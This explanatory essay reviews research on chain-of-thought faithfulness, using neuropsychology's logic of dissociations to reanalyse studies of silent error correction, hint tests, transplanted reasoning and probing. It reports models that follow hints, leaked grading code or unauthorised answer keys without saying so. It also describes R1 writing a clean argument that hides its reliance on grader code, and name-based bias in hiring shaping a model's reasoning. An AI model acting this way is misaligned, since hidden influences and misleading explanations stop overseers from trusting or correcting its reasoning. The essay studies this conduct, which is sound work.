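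Plaut's network learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings, and it had no separate parts for abstract and concrete words. One set of connections produced a rough version of a word's meaning, and a set of "clean-up" connections refined it. Removing 20% of the first set severely impaired the reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones. Removing 70% of the clean-up connections impaired the reading of concrete words more.

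The double dissociation arose because concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so the network learned to rely more on the clean-up connections for concrete words and more on the direct connections for abstract ones. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections. Bullinaria thinks the dispute is mostly about whether to call the two damaged locations "modules", and would rather avoid the word.

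Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, generalized the argument. He treated theories of the mind as diagrams of information flowing from inputs through modules to outputs, and asked which diagrams a researcher could tell apart after seeing every possible patient.

The answer depends on how damage works. Suppose two kinds of input can each lead to two kinds of response, giving four abilities, and all four use one central module. If damage to a part removes every ability that uses it, no patient can lose just one of the four. Destroying the module removes all of them, and destroying the path from an input or to a response removes two. A patient who had lost only one ability would show that this description of the system is wrong.

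But damage may be partial, as it was in Plaut's network. If one ability demands more of the central module than the other three do, mild damage can remove it alone. The resulting patient fits both the diagram with a shared module and a diagram in which that ability has its own path. Two abilities can even show a double dissociation while using the same two modules, if one ability demands more of the first module and the other demands more of the second.

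Glymour concluded that even simple problems of this kind appear hopeless unless researchers already know which abilities demand most from each module. He didn't think this made the research pointless, but he wanted more effort put into establishing those demands. For a chain of thought, this would mean measuring how well the model answers each kind of question with various amounts of text before comparing the effects of different edits.

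### Looking for a curve that changes direction

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, also argued that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations. They proposed looking for a *reversed association*, in which one change in conditions moves the scores on two tasks in the same direction and another moves them in opposite directions.

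A reversed association is impossible if a single process underlies both tasks and more of it always helps or always harms a given task. The scores would have to move together in every comparison or, if the process helps one task and harms the other, in opposite directions in every comparison.

The condition that more of the process always pushes a score the same way is essential. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, point out that without it, a reversed association is compatible with a single process. They also show that it doesn't prove that two processes are independent. Suppose that a task depends on two processes, p and q, and that q falls as p rises:

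Score = p + q, where q = −p²

Score = p − p²

The score rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls, although increasing either process while holding the other fixed always raises it. If another task depends only on p, the two tasks together can produce a reversed association, even though p completely determines q.

Psychologists have applied similar reasoning to healthy people. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, re-examined evidence that people have a fast, intuitive way of reasoning and a slow, deliberate one. In one well-known experiment, people judged whether arguments were valid. Under time pressure, they relied more on whether the conclusion was believable and less on whether it followed from the premises, which seemed to show that time pressure had suppressed the deliberate process.

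Stephens and colleagues plotted how often people accepted each kind of argument under time pressure against how often they accepted it without. The points fell very close to a single rising curve. One process, such as a sense of how strong an argument is, could therefore have produced both sets of judgements if time pressure changed how people turned that sense into answers. A single process could also explain much of the other evidence they examined for two kinds of reasoning.

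### Choosing the best explanation

Davies accepts most of these counterexamples but denies that they undermine neuropsychology, because researchers were always looking for the best explanation of a double dissociation, not deducing separate systems from it. Neural networks such as Plaut's are valuable because they add plausible rival explanations, but having more explanations doesn't make them all equally good.

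One can write the comparison between two theories as a ratio of probabilities, where DD is the double dissociation:

P(two routes | DD) ÷ P(one route | DD) = [P(DD | two routes) ÷ P(DD | one route)] × [P(two routes) ÷ P(one route)]

The last bracket is how plausible the theories were beforehand. The bracket before it is how much more likely the result is under one theory than under the other. Davies estimates part of this from an experiment by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, who trained a single-route network to form plurals and past tenses. They damaged it in 13,720 ways, each time removing a random 1% of its connections. By a strict standard, 126 of the damaged networks could still form regular past tenses but had lost the irregular ones, and one could still form the irregular ones but had lost the regular ones.

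A single route can therefore produce a double dissociation, but Davies puts the chance at about 1.3 in a million. Nobody had run the matching experiment on a two-route network. If we invent a rate of 130 in a million for that network, finding a double dissociation would make the two-route theory 100 times more probable relative to the one-route theory. If the two-route theory had started out 1,000 times less probable, it would still be the less likely of the two.

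The 1.3 in a million chance applies to two damaged networks picked at random. A researcher who searched all 13,720 for the most striking pair would be certain to find one. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes such cases as the expected tails of a bell curve. It therefore matters how many patients the researchers examined before finding their pair. Plunkett and Bandelow also suggest comparing how common the two opposite deficits are, because a two-route theory gives no reason to expect one to be over a hundred times rarer than the other.

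Results from small networks may also fail to generalize. Bullinaria and Chater found that double dissociations in some early models arose because a few individual units did most of the processing. In larger networks that spread the processing across more units, only single dissociations remained. We should therefore not give much weight to a rival explanation based on a toy network until someone has shown that it works at a realistic size.

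### Testing how models recover from mistakes

Yee and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. These models are long out of date, so the rates below are of historical interest only, but the design is still a useful test of the logic. For each model, the researchers took 300 correctly solved problems from each of four sets of maths word problems. They changed a number that the solution needed, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Whenever the model reached the right answer, they checked by hand how it had done so.

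In their main text, they call a recovery *faithful* if the model explicitly identifies the mistake before recovering, and *unfaithful* if it recovers without writing anything that identifies the mistake. In practice, they used broader categories. They also counted a recovery as faithful if the model redid the calculation or gave the correct value right after the mistake, without comment. They also counted it as unfaithful if the right value appeared with no visible explanation, or if the text after the mistake made no sense.

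They ran three experiments:

1. **Size of the mistake.** They raised a number by either 1 or 101, expecting the model to notice the larger change more often. In the TV problem, 7.2% would become 8.2% or an impossible 108.2%.
2. **Expecting mistakes.** They replaced ten random characters earlier in the reasoning, avoiding the numbers, so that the text looked unreliable. Separately, they told the model to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes".
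3. **Position of the mistake.** They compared mistakes in copying a number, mistakes in calculating a new one, and calculation mistakes that the text then repeated. They ran this experiment only on GPT-4.

The paper's examples show why the position might matter. In a problem about a vineyard that grows 5 tons of grapes per acre, the altered text said 7 tons. The model went back to 5, which it could reread in the question, and got the right answer. In another problem, 60 yogurts made 15 packs of four, but the altered text said 16. The model continued the number as 16.5 and used that in the rest of its calculation.

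In a third problem, the altered text twice listed Samantha's amount as $123 instead of $125, and the model used the wrong figure to work out that Daisy had $173. When it added everything up, it used the correct $125 for Samantha but kept the wrong amount for Daisy. The model had corrected one of the two figures without saying so, but this wouldn't count as a recovery because the final answer was still wrong.

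The table shows the results of the first two experiments as percentages of all responses, averaged over the four sets of problems.

| Change | Model | Faithful recovery | Unfaithful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger mistake | GPT-4 | 55% → 87% | 21% → 10% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 3% → 2% | 61% → 87% |
| | Llama 3 70B | 4% → 16% | 44% → 73% |
| Random characters | GPT-4 | 57% → 71% | 20% → 15% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 3% → 1% | 65% → 98% |
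| | Llama 3 70B | 4% → 3% | 56% → 65% |
| Told to look for mistakes | GPT-4 | 57% → 64% | 20% → 18% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 3% → 15% | 65% → 60% |
| | Llama 3 70B | 4% → 8% | 56% → 50% |

In the third experiment, GPT-4 recovered faithfully from 66% of copying mistakes, 57% of calculation mistakes and 17% of repeated ones. The corresponding rates of unfaithful recovery were 31%, 20% and 25%.

### Do the results show two mechanisms?

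Yee and colleagues' figures contain two clear exceptions to their claim that whatever increased one kind of recovery decreased the other. Larger mistakes increased both kinds in Llama, and GPT-4 showed both kinds less often for calculation mistakes than for copying mistakes.

The two kinds of recovery sometimes moved in opposite directions, but which one increased depended on the model. Larger mistakes made GPT-4 recover faithfully more often and unfaithfully less often, and had roughly the opposite effect on Claude. Claude's decrease in faithful recovery was small, from 30 to 20 of 979 responses, so it could be due to chance. The models may differ in how they handle mistakes, but these results don't show the same two mechanisms at work in all three.

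The researchers mostly tested whether a change affected the two kinds of recovery differently. It usually did, though not clearly for Llama with random characters or for GPT-4 with the instruction. But effects that merely differ are weaker evidence of separate processes than opposite effects are, and a single process can produce either.

A response also can't be both a faithful and an unfaithful recovery, whereas a patient can do well on both of the memory tasks that H.M. and K.F. did, repeating digits and learning word pairs. GPT-4 recovered faithfully from 87% of large mistakes, so it could have recovered unfaithfully from at most 13%. The rate of unfaithful recovery therefore had to fall from 21%, whatever the mechanism.

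One way to allow for this is to look only at responses without a faithful recovery. Among these, GPT-4 recovered unfaithfully in just under half of cases after small mistakes and in more than three quarters after large ones, so by this measure larger mistakes made unfaithful recovery more likely. The comparison isn't perfect, because the responses that remain in each group may involve different problems, but it shows how much the apparent dissociation depends on the choice of denominator.

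### One mechanism with two outcomes

A simple rival theory is that the model has only one mechanism, which detects mistakes with varying strength. If detection is weak, the model does nothing about the mistake. If it is moderate, the model uses the right figure without mentioning the mistake, and if it is strong, the model also writes that something was wrong.

To make this precise, suppose that noticing strength follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Below 0, the model doesn't correct the mistake. Between 0 and 1, it corrects it silently, and above 1, it states the correction. Making mistakes more obvious raises the average strength but leaves the two cut-offs alone:

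| Average noticing strength | No correction | Silent correction | Stated correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| 0 | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 24% | 69% |

When the average rises from 0 to 1.5, stated corrections increase from 16% to 69% and silent ones fall from 34% to 24%. Silent corrections fall only because many mistakes that the model would have corrected silently are now obvious enough for it to mention, so these opposite changes are not evidence of two mechanisms.

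If stated corrections stand for faithful recoveries and silent corrections for unfaithful ones, this explains the direction of every GPT-4 result in the first two experiments. It also explains why larger mistakes increased both kinds of recovery in Llama. When the average rises from −1.5 to 0, both kinds of correction become more common, because at −1.5 the model misses nearly all the mistakes.

The example also shows why a reversed association wouldn't prove that there is more than one mechanism here. As noticing strength rises from a low level, silent corrections first become more common and then less common. So the two outcomes can rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another, even though a single mechanism produces both.

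The theory fits Claude's results less well. Random characters raised its total recovery rate from 68% to 99%. Under the theory, they should therefore have raised noticing strength, and stated corrections should have increased. Instead, faithful recoveries fell from 30 to 7 out of about 975 responses, which is unlikely to be chance.

A fairer test of the theory uses two measures that should both rise with noticing strength: the rate of all recoveries and the rate of faithful ones. If there is one mechanism with fixed cut-offs, the condition with more recoveries overall must also have at least as many faithful ones. Claude's results break this rule:

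| Claude 3 Opus | All recoveries | Faithful recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 68% | 3% |
| Random characters | 99% | 1% |
| Told to look for mistakes | 75% | 15% |

Random characters led to more recoveries than the instruction did, but fewer faithful ones. Shallice looked for this pattern between patients, and here the two conditions take the place of patients A and B. Llama's results show the same pattern. Its overall recovery rate was 68% with random characters and 58% with the instruction, while its faithful recovery rate was 3% and 8%, respectively.

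GPT-4 passes this test within the second experiment but not when the first and third experiments are combined. It recovered from 97% of large calculation mistakes and 97% of copying mistakes, so noticing strength should have been about the same for both. But 87% of its responses to the large calculation mistakes were faithful recoveries, compared with 66% for the copying mistakes. Perhaps recopying the right number from the question without comment is easier than redoing a calculation without comment.

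So the simplest one-mechanism theory is wrong for all three models. A one-mechanism theory could still fit the results if each condition could change both the average noticing strength and how much that strength varies. But it could then fit any three percentages, so fitting these would not be evidence for it.

### Correcting a mistake and mentioning it

The results therefore suggest that at least two things vary, but these need not be the "two distinct modes of reasoning" that Yee and colleagues propose. The models might correct mistakes in the same way every time and have a separate tendency to mention the corrections. That would be more like Chater's allergies, where nearly everything is shared and a small difference produces the dissociation. An instruction to watch for mistakes could easily make a model mention them more often, and random characters could make it mention them less often.

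Llama's response to the instruction fits this explanation fairly well. Its total recovery rate hardly changed, from 60% to 58%, while faithful recoveries rose from 4% to 8% and unfaithful ones fell from 56% to 50%. Claude's total rose from 68% to 75%, so the instruction probably did more there than encourage comments. That isn't surprising, since it also asked the model to notice and fix mistakes.

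The way the researchers grouped responses also complicates the comparison. In Llama, most of the increase in unfaithful recovery after large mistakes came from responses with incoherent text after the mistake, which rose from about 2% to 25% of all responses. Responses that silently gave the right value rose only from 42% to 48%. Yee and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they excluded the incoherent responses, but a model that recovers after writing incoherent text may be doing something different from one that silently gives the right value.

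It is also uncertain how often silent recovery happens without an experimenter's intervention. Among 74 faulty solutions that GPT-4 wrote itself, the researchers found seven in which it made a calculation mistake and carried it forward, and six in which it tried to skip steps in a way that resembled unfaithful recovery. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the behaviour occurs naturally.

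Dissociations are still useful. Machery (2012), in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that they support better inferences than the common practice of judging what a brain area does by when it is active. But a dissociation is most informative when rival theories predict different results. Yee and colleagues didn't design their experiments to distinguish separate mechanisms from a single mechanism that is only sometimes mentioned in the chain of thought.

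A better experiment would tell the model to mention any correction it makes, without asking it to look harder for mistakes. If the same mechanism produces all corrections and only the model's comments vary, the instruction should turn silent corrections into stated ones without changing the total number of corrections. If stated corrections have their own mechanism, encouraging them should also correct some answers that would otherwise have been wrong. Running the same problems with and without the instruction would show which of these changes occurred on each problem.

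## Can reasoning drive the answer and still misreport its causes?

A model can follow a suggestion without mentioning it, just as it can silently correct a mistake. Suppose someone adds "A professor thinks the answer is B" to the TV problem, where B is 24%. The model restates the two figures, writes that 24% of all Huhulians therefore own at least four TVs, and answers B. Without the professor's opinion, it would have multiplied the figures and answered D.

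This reasoning might pass truncation and corruption tests. The model might answer D if someone cuts the reasoning off before the false conclusion, and again if someone changes the figure in that conclusion to 7.2%. These results would show that the answer depends on the reasoning, but nothing in the reasoning indicates that the professor's opinion led the model to misread the question. Because that opinion stays in the prompt throughout both tests, they can show how the reasoning affected the answer but not how the opinion affected the reasoning.

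To find out whether a model's reasoning misreports the causes of its answer, an experimenter has to alter the question. In a *hint test*, the experimenter asks each question with and without a hint, picks out the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checks whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning.

### When an accurate account makes no difference

The reverse can happen when a model accurately writes out a calculation it has already done silently. In the study of eleven models, which Dhoot (2026) also describes in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, some hints required multiplying two large numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 usually wrote out the multiplication when it followed these hints, although it didn't need to.

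Damage tests can therefore give honest reasoning a worse score than reasoning that leaves out a hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compares chains from problems a model solved unaided with chains in which it switched to a user's correct answer without mentioning that the user had suggested it. Deleting text should matter less in the unaided chains, because the model found those problems manageable. According to the paper, this difference is partly built into the comparison, since the two sets of chains come from different problems.

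### The first hint tests

In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced hint tests in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They biased models towards particular answers, for example by suggesting one or by giving worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models often followed the bias but rarely mentioned it. These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the design.

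*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if two versions of a question get different answers while the reasoning stays about the same, the question can't be affecting the answer only through the reasoning. In the TV example, however, the professor's opinion changes the argument as well as the answer, so its influence may still run through the text. A low rate of mentions doesn't show whether the opinion acts through the text or at least partly bypasses it.

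Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the method to two reasoning models in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a black square next to the suggested option, and code that seemed to reveal the answer the grader would accept. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. For a group of more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

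Chains that didn't mention the hints were substantially longer on average than those that did, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training Claude to reason better on hard maths and coding problems initially increased how often it mentioned hints, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings fewer than 2% of its chains mentioned using them.

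Some switches to the hinted answer happen by chance. Suppose a hint points to B and a model, when asked again with the hint, switches to B on 20 of 100 questions and to each of the two remaining options on 5. About 5 of the 20 switches to B were probably chance, and one can't expect the model to mention the hint in those cases. Chen and colleagues made this kind of correction. It works less well when the hint is correct, because a model that got a question wrong may get it right the second time without relying on the hint.

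### Results on newer models

Models released since then mention hints more often in some tests, though the rates vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. By one measure, they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge the hint.

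Young's DeepSeek-R1 result was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. The hints were more explicit than those in the original study, and the model may have changed, but the judging method also affects the result. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young assessed the same 10,276 cases in several ways. One method searched for keywords and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. Another asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the model had relied on the hint to reach its answer.

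| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader's expected answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude often judged that their reasoning didn't rely on the professor's opinion. A keyword search can't distinguish "the professor says B, so B" from "the professor says B, but I'll work it out myself". The choice of judge also changed the ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models by keywords and panel but seventh according to Claude.

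The rates also depend on whether one reads the reasoning or the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though short final answers may leave out the hint simply for brevity.

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (Redwood Research, 2026) tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and several GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic had written in some recent system cards that its models now used hints too rarely for such tests to be informative. Redwood found that every Claude model still followed hints, though they followed wrong hints less often than older models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never followed a user's wrong opinion, but it followed a black square marking a wrong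 answer on 24% of eligible questions, and it followed leaked grading code more often than any other hint.

The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates in the study and rarely mentioned them. However, OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning, so some mentions might have been lost. Redwood could read only summaries of GPT-5's reasoning too, yet GPT-5 mentioned hints fairly often, so summarising alone may not explain why the GPT-5.6 models mentioned them less.

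All 30 models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points when Redwood dropped questions that the model sometimes got right without a hint. An automated research system ran these experiments, and the person who directed it was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

One of Redwood's examples shows how hard it can be to judge whether a model has acknowledged relying on a hint. DeepSeek-R1 had to decide what doctors should do when a competent 87-year-old woman refuses insulin. It concluded several times that they should respect her refusal (option C). It also noticed the hint, leaked grading code that accepted only option B, seeking a legal guardian, and decided to "go with that". It then wrote a second, tidier argument for B that didn't mention the code. Anyone who read only that argument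 would not know why the model chose B. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the model had acknowledged relying on the hint, while Claude 3 Opus judged that it hadn't.

### Moving the reasoning to a prompt without the hint

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues tested whether a hint can act through reasoning that never mentions it. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B questions from MMLU with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points, and for each of these they picked one chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then did the following:

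1. They cut the chain after its first sentence and put that sentence into a new prompt, which had the same question but no hint.
2. They let the model continue from there 100 times and counted how often it gave the answer that the hint had favoured.
3. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on, until they had transplanted the whole chain.

When Macar and colleagues transplanted more of the chain into a prompt without the hint, the model gave the hinted answer more often, so the influence must have come from the transplanted text. It usually built up gradually, without a jump at any one sentence, and the model didn't immediately notice the bias and backtrack. They call this *nudged reasoning*. In their view, the model is genuinely reasoning, but the hint slightly biases which facts it brings up and when it reconsiders.

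Small biases can add up to a large effect. Suppose a model writes 11 sentences, each of which independently supports either the right answer or the hinted one, and chooses the answer with more support. If each sentence has a 40% chance of supporting the hinted answer, the model will choose that answer about 25% of the time. If a hint raises that chance to 50%, the model will choose the hinted answer 50% of the time, even though no single sentence looks suspicious.

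The rising curves alone don't prove that the hint caused this bias. Macar and colleagues selected chains that ended in the hinted answer, and any chain that supports B tends to push the model towards B, regardless of why the model wrote it. They could have tested this by transplanting chains that reached the same wrong answers without a hint.

Other evidence does connect the hint to the wording. In the full set of chains, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a companion article about an earlier stage of the work, reports that the sentences that most increased support for the hinted answer tended to be those the hint had affected most. It adds that more capable models often accepted the flawed reasoning, even though they could easily answer the questions themselves. These checks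 were informal, but they suggest that looking for bad logic may not reveal a nudge.

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a different gender or ethnicity. Models virtually never mention such influences in their reasoning. But the names affected which points the model raised, such as whether a candidate was too senior for the job, and those points affected its decision. On average, the choice of points accounted for an estimated 77.5% of the names' effect, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

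People can also give sincere but false explanations of what they do. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient after surgeons had cut the main connection between his brain's hemispheres to treat severe epilepsy. They showed his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, a chicken claw, and his right hemisphere a snowy scene. When he chose matching pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. He confidently explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. This shows that a fluent explanation can be wrong without any intent to deceive, so a model that leaves out a hint isn't necessarily lying. But it doesn't show that models explain themselves in the same way. The patient's speaking hemisphere had never seen the snow, and he gave his reason after pointing, so it couldn't have caused his choice. A language model can read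 the hint as it writes, and the transplant experiment suggests that what it writes can help cause its answer.

### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

The disagreement about hint tests is partly about what an explanation must include. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short account of a network's computation must leave things out, so a missing hint may show only that the account is incomplete. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) counts incompleteness as a type of unfaithfulness. If faithfulness means accurately representing how the model reached its answer, a minor omission seems harmless, but omitting the factor that changed the answer is harder to justify.

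Models may also have little reason to mention a hint. The companion article on nudged reasoning points out that developers train models to write text that helps them find right answers, such as intermediate results or facts they need to combine. A hint is already in the prompt, so repeating it rarely helps.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on school science and yes-or-no questions. At least 80% of the chains in each setting were unfaithful by the hint test. When they replaced each of these chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. For Llama-3.2-3B, they also used the unlearning test of Tutek and colleagues, which found a step that mattered in at least half of these chains it could be applied to.

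These results show that some of the chains affected the model's answers, but not that the chains were accurate. The misreading in the TV example would also pass the dots test, because it leads the model to B. A chain can therefore pass a damage test even though it leaves out the professor.

They also separated the hint's influence through the text from its influence outside it. Writing P(question, chain) for the probability of the hinted answer, they calculated:

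Effect outside the text = P(hinted question, original chain) − P(original question, original chain)

Effect through the text = P(original question, hinted chain) − P(original question, original chain)

Suppose the model gives B a probability of 5% with the original question and chain. If adding the professor's opinion to the question but keeping the original chain raises this to 15%, the effect outside the text is 10 percentage points. If the original question with the chain the model wrote after seeing the opinion gives 65%, the effect through the text is 60 points.

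When the hint was a professor's opinion, it had a clear effect through the text for all three models on every set of questions. The effect outside the text was generally larger when the prompt's metadata revealed the answer and smaller when a black square marked it. This fits the idea that an obvious hint lets the model settle on an answer directly, while a subtle one works more through its reasoning. But some chains state their answer, so part of the effect through the text may come from copying that answer, as in Garcia's experiments with answer lines. The transplant experiment is better evidence on this point because it shows the influence growing before the chain is complete.

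Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a model often mentions the hint if it gets more attempts. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for close to 90% of questions. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and more attempts hardly increased mentions of the metadata and black-square hints.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each attempt had a 13.4% chance of including a mention, the chance of at least one in 16 would be

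1 − (1 − 0.134)^16 ≈ 0.90

So a model could reach 90% even if a reader of a single chain would miss the hint 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava think the variation in results between hints counts against random mentions, but the same variation would arise if the chance of a mention were close to zero for metadata and black squares.

The judging was also weak. The model they used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31% of those that human readers found, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Their findings still held when they kept only chains that contained none of the hint's words. They are right that failing to mention the hint doesn't by itself prove that the rest of the reasoning is false or had no effect on the answer, but it does mean that readers can't rely on the reasoning to include everything that affected the answer.

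### Hints that take work to use

All the hints above are easy to use, because the model only has to copy a letter. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model should be less able to leave out reasoning that it can only do by writing it down. They compared simple hints with complex ones that required arithmetic. For example, a complex hint might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, where X is 23 and D is 3. The sum is 26, and dividing it by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C.

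In earlier tests, Gemini models followed simple hints without mentioning them at a rate well above chance. With complex hints, the rate fell close to chance, and models that did follow the hints reasoned about them openly. Dhoot repeated the test on eleven models from six families, testing each model only on questions it could usually answer. Unmentioned simple hints raised the rate of hinted answers in every model, by 3 to 38 points, with the largest increase in GPT-5.5. Complex hints had much less effect, though the later paper, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, reports an increase of 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B.

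A fall in unmentioned hint use doesn't by itself show that models can't hide their use of complex hints. Dhoot notes that the models may have been unable to decode those hints, or less likely to use hints during such demanding work.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reduced this problem in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave two Claude models and a Qwen model maths problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers, so the models couldn't easily guess them. METR used only clues that the models could reliably decode in writing, and worded the prompt so that the models usually used the clues.

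METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning. A model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps needed to decode it in only three of these runs. But when METR counted only explicit mentions of the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR gives an invented example in which a model attributes the sum 7 + 8 × 2 to a dream and then works it out in full, showing the steps but misreporting where they came from.

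This also helps to explain an apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues, who found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. METR found that the three hints it borrowed from the earlier work were trivial for every model it tested, so the models had no need to write about them even when the question was hard.

METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge from the reasoning alone whether a model had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs with clues and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. It did about as well when the clues were trivial, even though models often failed to mention those. However, the models couldn't solve these problems unaided, so a correct answer without a sound solution suggested that they had used a clue. A nudge leaves no such sign when the model could plausibly have answered the question either way, and in the informal checks of nudged reasoning, even more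 capable models often missed the nudge.

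## Can evidence from inside the model check the tests?

Lanham and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they couldn't check whether their tests measured faithfulness, because they had no independent record of how their model reached its answers. Neuropsychologists have no such record for their patients either, but they can compare the effects of brain damage with results from brain imaging and electrical stimulation. Researchers can make a similar comparison for a language model if they have its weights, because they can then read or change any value inside it while it runs.

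In the TV problem, researchers might try to read the answer D from the network's activations before the model writes it, which is called *probing*. They might copy activations from a run in which the model wrote 20% into a run in which it wrote 24%, and check whether the answer changes to match. This is called *patching*. Or they might retrain the model to *unlearn* the multiplication and then see whether it still answers D.

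### Reading the answer early

A probe is a small program that learns to predict something about a model from its activations. Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict which option DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS 120B would finally choose on MMLU questions, given only part of the reasoning. Probes that used activations from a single token did little better than chance. Probes that combined activations from all the text so far did much better, and they also worked on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions with little or no extra training.

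On MMLU, the probes could often predict the final answer from the start, well before a second language model could predict it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, the probes and the second model both started near chance. For DeepSeek-R1, they then improved at almost the same rate, with an average difference in slope of 0.012, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. For GPT-OSS, the difference was 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.435 on MMLU. Forced answers had shown much the same pattern. The agreement is useful because probes don't interrupt the model and make it choose, as forced answers do.

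On an MMLU question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first predicted an answer that fitted an older version of the language. The probe and the text both switched to another answer when R1's reasoning reached the difference between the versions.

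Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models trained on R1's output. Probes could generally read the answer earlier in larger models. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

### What backtracking coincides with

Reasoning models often write that they have made a mistake or want to reconsider. If such statements are only for show, they should be just as common when a probe is confident throughout as when the probe isn't. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had a language model mark every paragraph in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation.

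In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence in R1's final answer was at least 90% throughout. These responses contained 2.0 turning points per 100 paragraphs, compared with 4.5 in the others. Backtracking in the narrow sense was rare in both groups, at about 0.1 and 0.3 per 100 paragraphs.

This is some evidence that expressions of doubt reflect real uncertainty, but the paper's abstract overstates it by saying they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence. If responses in the two groups were equally long, about a quarter of the turning points would come from responses in which the probe's confidence stayed high throughout.

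The timing of reconsiderations is even less clear. For R1 on MMLU, they were twice as common shortly after a large shift in the probe's confidence as elsewhere. This didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the turning points tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially with the definition of a large shift and the number of paragraphs that counted as "shortly after". Backtracking is more common on questions where R1 is less certain, but a reader can't assume that a particular "wait" marks the moment when the model's confidence shifted.

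Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used a logit lens to check at each step of nine models' reasoning whether the network gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. They compared this with whether the text had already stated that answer. The two agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps. Agreement ranged from 4% on a set of planning problems for Qwen2.5-32B to 92% on MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge-heavy questions, for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output.

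In 58% of the detected mismatches, the internal signal had barely changed while the model kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy, so the text edit and the internal measure give consistent results here.

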